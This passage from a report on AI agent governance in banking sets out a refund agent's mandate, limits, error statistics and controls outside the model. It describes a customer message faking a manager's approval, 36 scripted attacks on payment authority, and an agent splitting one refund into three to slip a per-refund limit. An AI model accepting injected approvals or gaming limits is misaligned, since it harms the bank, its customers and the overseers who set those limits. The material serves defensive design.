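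The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), goes into more detail. IMDA wants an agent's authority to be "scoped, time- or session-bound, non-transferable", and no wider than the task needs. The framework covers every industry. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

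IMDA also has a rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. If the head of customer service may approve only £1 million of refunds a month, they shouldn't sign a mandate for £2 million a month. This is easy to overlook because a bank may have set their limit per payment but not per month.

IMDA is less clear about payments. It lists them among the irreversible actions that might need a person's approval, which would rule out the refund agent if a bank took it literally. But it also describes a more autonomous arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. Since the list only gives examples, it seems fairer to read IMDA as allowing payments below that amount without individual approval, at least for small refunds to a bank's own customers.

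*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by former acting OCC head Mike Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a template. The proposed profile names an accountable owner and describes how much the agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The profile also has an end date and lists the changes that would void it.

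Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading an account has no side effects, a letter to a customer is "hard to reverse", and moving funds is irreversible. The refund agent does all of these, so "issues refunds" doesn't fully describe its powers. A profile is evidence about an agent but doesn't authorise anything, so someone at the bank still has to sign off.

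### A one-page mandate for the refund agent

The figures in this specimen are invented, and a real bank would choose its own.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Approver | The head of customer service, by name, who may approve up to £3 million of refunds a month |
| Deputy | A named deputy, who may stop the agent or narrow this mandate but may not widen or renew it |
| Agent | The refund agent, in the version the validators tested, with the same instructions and six tools. It may not pass this authority to another agent |
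| Permitted act | Refund a fee that the bank should not have charged under its fee schedule, and send the matching approved letter |
| Who it may affect | Existing personal customers. The money goes to the account that paid the fee |
| Limit per refund | The fee paid or £250, whichever is lower |
| Limit per customer | £250 in any 90 days, across all accounts and complaints |
| Cumulative limits | £120,000 a day and £2 million in any 30 days. The duty manager may raise the 30-day limit to £2.5 million |
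| Reversibility | Refunds above £100 wait until the next working day, so that staff can cancel them. The bank makes up any underpayment it finds within five working days |
| Excluded cases | Financial difficulty, bereavement, illness, suspected fraud, and any refund smaller than the customer asked for. These go to a clerk |
| Evidence | The validation report, and 500 refunds that staff reworked without finding an error |
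| Monitoring | Staff rework 100 random refunds a month and 50 from unusual accounts. The approver reads weekly figures by account type |
| Automatic pause | The day's average refund is below £30 or above £55, or one customer group gets back a share of disputed fees 5 percentage points below the rest |
| Stop control | The approver, deputy or duty manager may stop the agent at any time without giving a reason. Staff test this monthly |
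| Records | For each refund, the complaint, the fee schedule, the results from each tool, and the versions in use |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |
| Voiding events | A new model, instruction or tool that the validators have not accepted; a new fee schedule; the loss of any limit in the payment system; a new approver, after ten working days |
| Signatures | The approver, for the authority to pay. The head of model risk, for the evidence |

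The exclusion for refunds smaller than the customer asked for deals with part of the underpayment problem. The agent already sends refusals to a clerk, and paying £12 to someone who asked for £30 is a refusal of £18. The exclusion doesn't help customers who never name a figure, and if most complainants ask for too much, the clerks will get a lot of work. The bank should count such cases in a month of old complaints before it signs.

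The overnight wait makes some of the larger refunds reversible for a few hours, and is only a small inconvenience to customers who have often waited days already. It would be less useful for a £20 refund, since nobody is likely to look at it in time.

### What 500 clean checks prove

The specimen assumes a better agent than the one in earlier examples, which got 2% of refunds wrong. An agent with that error rate would get through 500 random checks without an error about once in 24,000 attempts. So passing all 500 checks is evidence that the error rate is below 2%, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

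If the true error rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of finding no errors in 500 checks is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. At an error rate of 0.6%, that chance is about 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one error in the sample more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.6% the upper limit at 95% confidence. When a sample has no errors, dividing three by the number of checks closely approximates this limit.

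An error rate of 0.6% on 40,000 refunds a month would mean 240 wrong refunds. If each one wasted the full £250, the bank would lose £60,000 a month. Most refunds are nearer £40, so the loss would be about £10,000. The true error rate may also be far below the limit.

The limit gets worse quickly if something went wrong with the checks:

- If the staff found one error in the 500, the upper limit would rise to about 0.95%, or 380 refunds a month.
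- If they notice only half of the errors in front of them, a clean result supports a limit of only 1.2%, or 480 refunds.
- If they miss two-thirds, as the primary care doctors did with flawed AI drafts, the limit is 1.8%, or 720 refunds.

That strengthens the case for having staff work out each refund before they see the agent's answer.

More checks lower the limit, but slowly. To bring it down to 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 clean checks, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. That might be worth doing once, but probably not after every update.

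The overall figure also doesn't show how the agent performs on small groups, such as the 40 refunds a month to discontinued accounts. A random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and even 100 error-free past cases from those accounts would show only that the agent gets fewer than about 3% of them wrong.

### One fault repeated 40,000 times

The £60,000 figure assumes that the agent will keep making the kinds of mistakes it could have made during the checks, about as often. A new fault breaks that assumption. If somebody uploads a damaged fee schedule and the agent refunds every customer the maximum, forty thousand refunds of £250, each within the limit, would cost £10 million in a month, more than 160 times the earlier estimate.

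The £10 million figure is based on normal volume. But if enough complaints came in, the agent could pay about £50 million in a month of working days at the suggested technical maximum of 20 refunds a minute.

The cumulative limits guard against this kind of fault. The agent pays about £77,000 on a normal day, so a limit of £120,000 leaves room for busier days. With the damaged fee schedule, the agent would reach the limit after 480 refunds, or two hours at its usual speed. The bank would lose at most £120,000 that day, and somebody would have to find out why the agent had stopped before restarting it. The actual loss would be smaller, because refunds above £100 wait overnight and staff could cancel them.

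A shared fault can also make refunds too small. If the agent paid every customer £18 less than the bank owed, customers would be short by £720,000 a month, and no spending limit would stop it. But the average refund would drop from £40 to £22, which is why the specimen pauses the agent when the average is too low as well as too high. If the fault affected only the 40 discontinued accounts, the total would fall by £720 out of £1.6 million, too little to notice in the average. The bank would then have to rely on the extra checks of unusual accounts.

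### The same rule for 500 patients

Suppose a hospital has doctors check the renewal agent's decisions for 500 patients, and they find no errors. The upper limit on the error rate is again 0.6%, which means up to 18 wrong renewals a month if the agent handles 3,000. (Utah's 250 checks for each group of medicines would leave the limit at 1.2%, even if they found no errors.) The hospital might tolerate 18 wrong renewals of an antihistamine but not of a blood thinner, and it can't cap the harm in pounds.

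The safety case imagined earlier assumed that the agent would miss an overdue blood test once in 10,000 renewals. To support that figure with ordinary checks, doctors would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a miss. That is ten months of the hospital's entire volume, and far more than a pilot of 500 patients would produce.

Planted cases are much more efficient. The hospital could create 500 test records with an overdue blood test and see whether the agent stops all of them. If it does, the agent probably misses fewer than 0.6% of overdue tests. If 2% of real patients have an overdue test, that means at most about one error in 8,300 renewals, close to what the safety case assumed. But planted cases only test for dangers somebody has already thought of, so the doctors still need to check ordinary patients to find the others.

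A shared fault is possible here too. If the laboratory feed stopped updating, the agent might treat old results as current for every patient. A limit of 150 renewals a day would barely affect normal work, and a one-day delay before the pharmacy dispenses would give staff time to cancel renewals. Someone who has run out of tablets can't wait a day, so urgent requests would have to go to a person.

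### Putting the limits where the agent can't change them

Signing the mandate doesn't change how the agent behaves, and copying the limits into its instructions isn't enough to enforce them. A customer's message might include "a manager has approved £2,000 for this case", and the agent might treat that as a real approval. IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system because an agent can bypass or "forget" limits in its instructions.

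Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a strict version of this. The model may suggest a payment but never holds the authority to make it. For the refund agent, their design would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent submits a proposed refund with the customer, the account, the fee and the amount.
2. A separate program confirms which agent is asking, that the mandate is live, and that the refund is within every limit.
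3. If so, it issues a permit for that exact refund, which expires soon and works only once.
4. The payment system checks the permit and pays. Without a valid permit, it pays nothing.
5. The program records a reason for each decision, which doesn't depend on the agent's own explanation.

If the checking program can't reach the register of mandates, it refuses, or it passes the case to a person.

The researchers tested this with 36 scripted attacks, including payments over the limit, changed recipients, expired mandates and reused permits. All 36 succeeded when the agent could reach the payment system directly, and 20 succeeded when the software running the agent did some common checks. None got past the separate program. All three arrangements allowed the eight legitimate payments.

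These results are less impressive than they look, because the test used no live AI model, and a mandatory check will stop every attack it was written to stop. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this. The result for the middle arrangement is more useful because it shows how much can get through when the same software runs the agent and checks it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's July framework works similarly, with a checkpoint just before the agent acts. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the checkpoint compares each proposed action with a rulebook and can deny it, escalate it, let it go ahead or observe it. Rules can come from the firm's own policies and mandates. One of the paper's examples is an agent that makes routine payments within a predefined mandate.

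In IMDA's framework, Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, describes using an agent to run its monthly payroll under a class-level mandate that lasts for one pay cycle. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use, caps expenses, and limits the total transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The account is the company's own and includes no failure figures.

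Software can't enforce the whole page. Gong and colleagues distinguish between rules that a program can enforce, facts that it has to accept as given, and judgements that only people can make. A program can enforce the £250 limit. The exclusion for customers in financial difficulty depends on whether a clerk, or another program, has marked the account correctly. People have to judge whether £2 million a month is a sensible amount to risk.

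The bank must also check that the enforced limits match the written ones. An engineer could raise the cap to £1,000 for a test and forget to lower it. Hsu and colleagues would treat a mismatch between a document and the agent's actual permissions as a conflict for the owner to resolve. The bank can check the cap each month by having the agent's account try to refund £251.

### One refund split into three

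A customer is owed £600, and the agent may pay at most £250 per refund. It pays £200 on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then closes the complaint. Every payment is within the limit. The agent needn't have intended to evade the limit, because if its instructions reward it for resolving complaints, splitting the refund is an obvious way to resolve one.

The specimen therefore limits what each customer can receive in any 90-day period. A limit that reset on fixed calendar dates would be weaker, since the agent could pay £250 on 31 March and another £250 on 1 April. The total also has to cover all of the customer's accounts and complaints, or the agent could pay £250 twice for two complaints about one fee. For joint accounts, the safest approach is to count a refund against both holders, although that will sometimes send an innocent second claim to a clerk.

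Splitting can happen between agents too. If the bank runs three copies of the refund agent and each keeps its own total, one customer could receive £750. The payment system should keep a single total for the mandate across all copies.

Permissions that look harmless separately can also cause harm when different agents combine them. Suppose one agent may update customers' bank details, and the refund agent may pay refunds to whatever account is on file. A fraudster who persuades the first agent to change a customer's details can then complain about a fee and collect that customer's refund. Hsu and colleagues want firms to record such combined actions and to test the agents together. A simpler defence for refunds is to pay only into the account that paid the fee.

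### Fair decisions that add up to an unfair result

Failures are hardest to prevent when every act follows the rules. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) shows how this could happen in lending. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but they used a simulation and no bank data.

The simulation has two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy on average. One group has thin credit files, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain (0.65 on the researchers' scale, against 0.30). Each of 200 lending programs estimates how creditworthy an applicant is, then makes a deduction for uncertainty:

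score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

The local control checks that a program treats applicants with the same score alike. Every program passes on every decision.

At the start, caution averages 0.3, so a program deducts 0.09 from applicants with full files and 0.195 from those with thin ones. Over 400 steps, the programs become more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. If caution reached 1.0, the deductions would be 0.30 and 0.65, and far more applicants with thin files would fall below the line. Across 20 runs, the average gap in approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, and the local control never recorded a violation.

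In another version, the researchers monitored the gap across all the programs. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, they reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and applied a correction. The gap then stayed at 5.2 points.

The researchers built the simulation to produce this problem, so the 41 points are no guide to real lending. Their correction also relied on a perfect, instant measurement of the gap, which no bank has. But regardless of these numbers, treating people with the same score alike can't guarantee fair results if the score is biased against one group.

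The refund agent could do something similar without any other agents. Suppose it pays less when a complaint contains little evidence. A customer who quotes the fee schedule gets £40 back, and one who writes "you charged me wrong" gets £20. If customers who write in a second language tend to send shorter complaints, they'll get less on average, even though the agent applies the same rule to everyone and never refunds more than £250.

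That is why the specimen compares the share of disputed fees that different groups get back. The bank may not know which customers write in a second language, and collecting that information has its own legal risks. It could start with data it already holds, such as age, account type and whether the customer complained by letter or through the app. For a group with only 40 refunds a month, chance alone could produce a 5-percentage-point gap, so the bank should look at several months together before drawing strong conclusions.

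### A class drawn too widely

A mandate to "resolve fee complaints up to £250" would allow more than the specimen does, although the wording sounds similar. The agent could also make goodwill payments, waive future fees, and settle a complaint about a mis-sold account by refunding one month's charge, even though the customer might be owed thousands.

A bank can test the wording by giving two experienced clerks the same 50 complaints and asking each which ones the mandate covers. If they disagree about eight, the agent will have trouble with those too, and the bank should either rewrite the class or exclude the kinds of complaint they disagreed about.

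The mandate should also limit the class to the kinds of cases on which the agent has been tested enough. Suppose validators test an agent on 5,000 past complaints, of which only 30 concern the accounts of people who have died. Even if the agent gets all 30 right, its true error rate on such complaints could be nearly 10%. The overall result looks excellent because the other 4,970 complaints were easier or more familiar. Clerks should keep handling complaints about dead customers' accounts until the bank has tested the agent on many more of them.

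IMDA gives a decent example of using narrower classes instead of a single mandate for all "IT requests". Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. An engineer has to approve the agent's proposal for another 30%. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

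Narrow classes have drawbacks. If the bank has 60 mandates for one agent, the head of customer service won't read them properly, and some complaints will fit none of them. The bank should send anything that fits no class to a clerk, and merge classes when their error rates, harms and controls turn out to be much the same.

### When conditions drift

The bank can specify that a new model or a new fee schedule voids the mandate. Gradual drift is harder to specify, because there may be no particular day on which the agent stops being the one the bank approved.

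It can help to monitor the pattern of the agent's decisions as well as its violations. In another simulation, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues gave agents eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. The agents' behaviour first shifted among the permitted kinds and only later towards the prohibited one. A monitor that compared all the agent's actions with the expected pattern typically raised the alarm 65 steps before the violation, against 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The pattern monitor was bound to do well because the researchers designed the drift to happen in that order, and real drift may give no such warning.

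The bank already has figures on how often the agent passes complaints to clerks. If the rate falls from its usual 20% to 10% over two months, the agent hasn't broken any rule. It may have improved, or it may have started deciding cases that it used to recognise as difficult. Either way, someone should rework a sample of the kinds of complaint it no longer passes on.

An expiry date catches changes that nobody noticed. Hsu and colleagues raise the possibility of going further and cancelling approval automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it on fresh evidence. A forgotten agent would then stop instead of running for years. The danger is that a busy manager renews approval every month without checking the evidence. The specimen also requires renewal after material changes, as Han recommends, and sets an interval long enough for the approver to have new evidence to review.

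Each change of model also makes the old checks less useful. If staff rework 100 random refunds a month and the provider replaces the model every six months, the bank never has more than 600 checks on any one version. Even if all 600 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is still 0.5%, or 200 refunds a month. The validators can add test cases before each release, but the bank shouldn't combine three years of clean checks on six models and treat the agent as proven. The validators would also have to tighten the 2% pass mark suggested earlier for minor updates, because it is far too lenient for an agent this accurate.

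Han adds that keeping the same version of a provider's model doesn't preserve everything that affected a past decision. The records the specimen requires won't let the bank rerun a refund decision exactly, but they should let a person see what information the agent had.

### The approver leaves

In September the head of customer service resigns. The agent works as well as before, and all the test results still hold. But nobody now in the job has accepted the risk, and the person who knew why the limit was £250 has gone. Hsu and colleagues include a change of owner among the events that normally void a profile.

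Stopping the agent the same day would be the cleanest response, but it would leave clerks to handle about 1,920 refunds a day. If a clerk needs ten minutes to decide each complaint from the beginning, the bank would need 40 extra clerks by the next morning. Under that pressure, someone senior would probably sign a new mandate without reading it.

The specimen allows ten working days instead. During that time, the deputy can stop the agent or lower its limits but can't raise them. The new head, or whoever is standing in, reads the evidence and either signs a new mandate or lets the old one lapse while the bank moves staff onto the queue. A British senior manager would have to look into the inherited controls anyway to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

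The payment system should enforce the deadline, ideally by linking the mandate to the bank's staff records, so that nobody has to remember it. The deadline should also apply when a reorganisation moves complaints to another department but leaves the approver's title unchanged. The agent should stop at once if the deputy has left as well, or if the bank removed the approver because of something the agent did.
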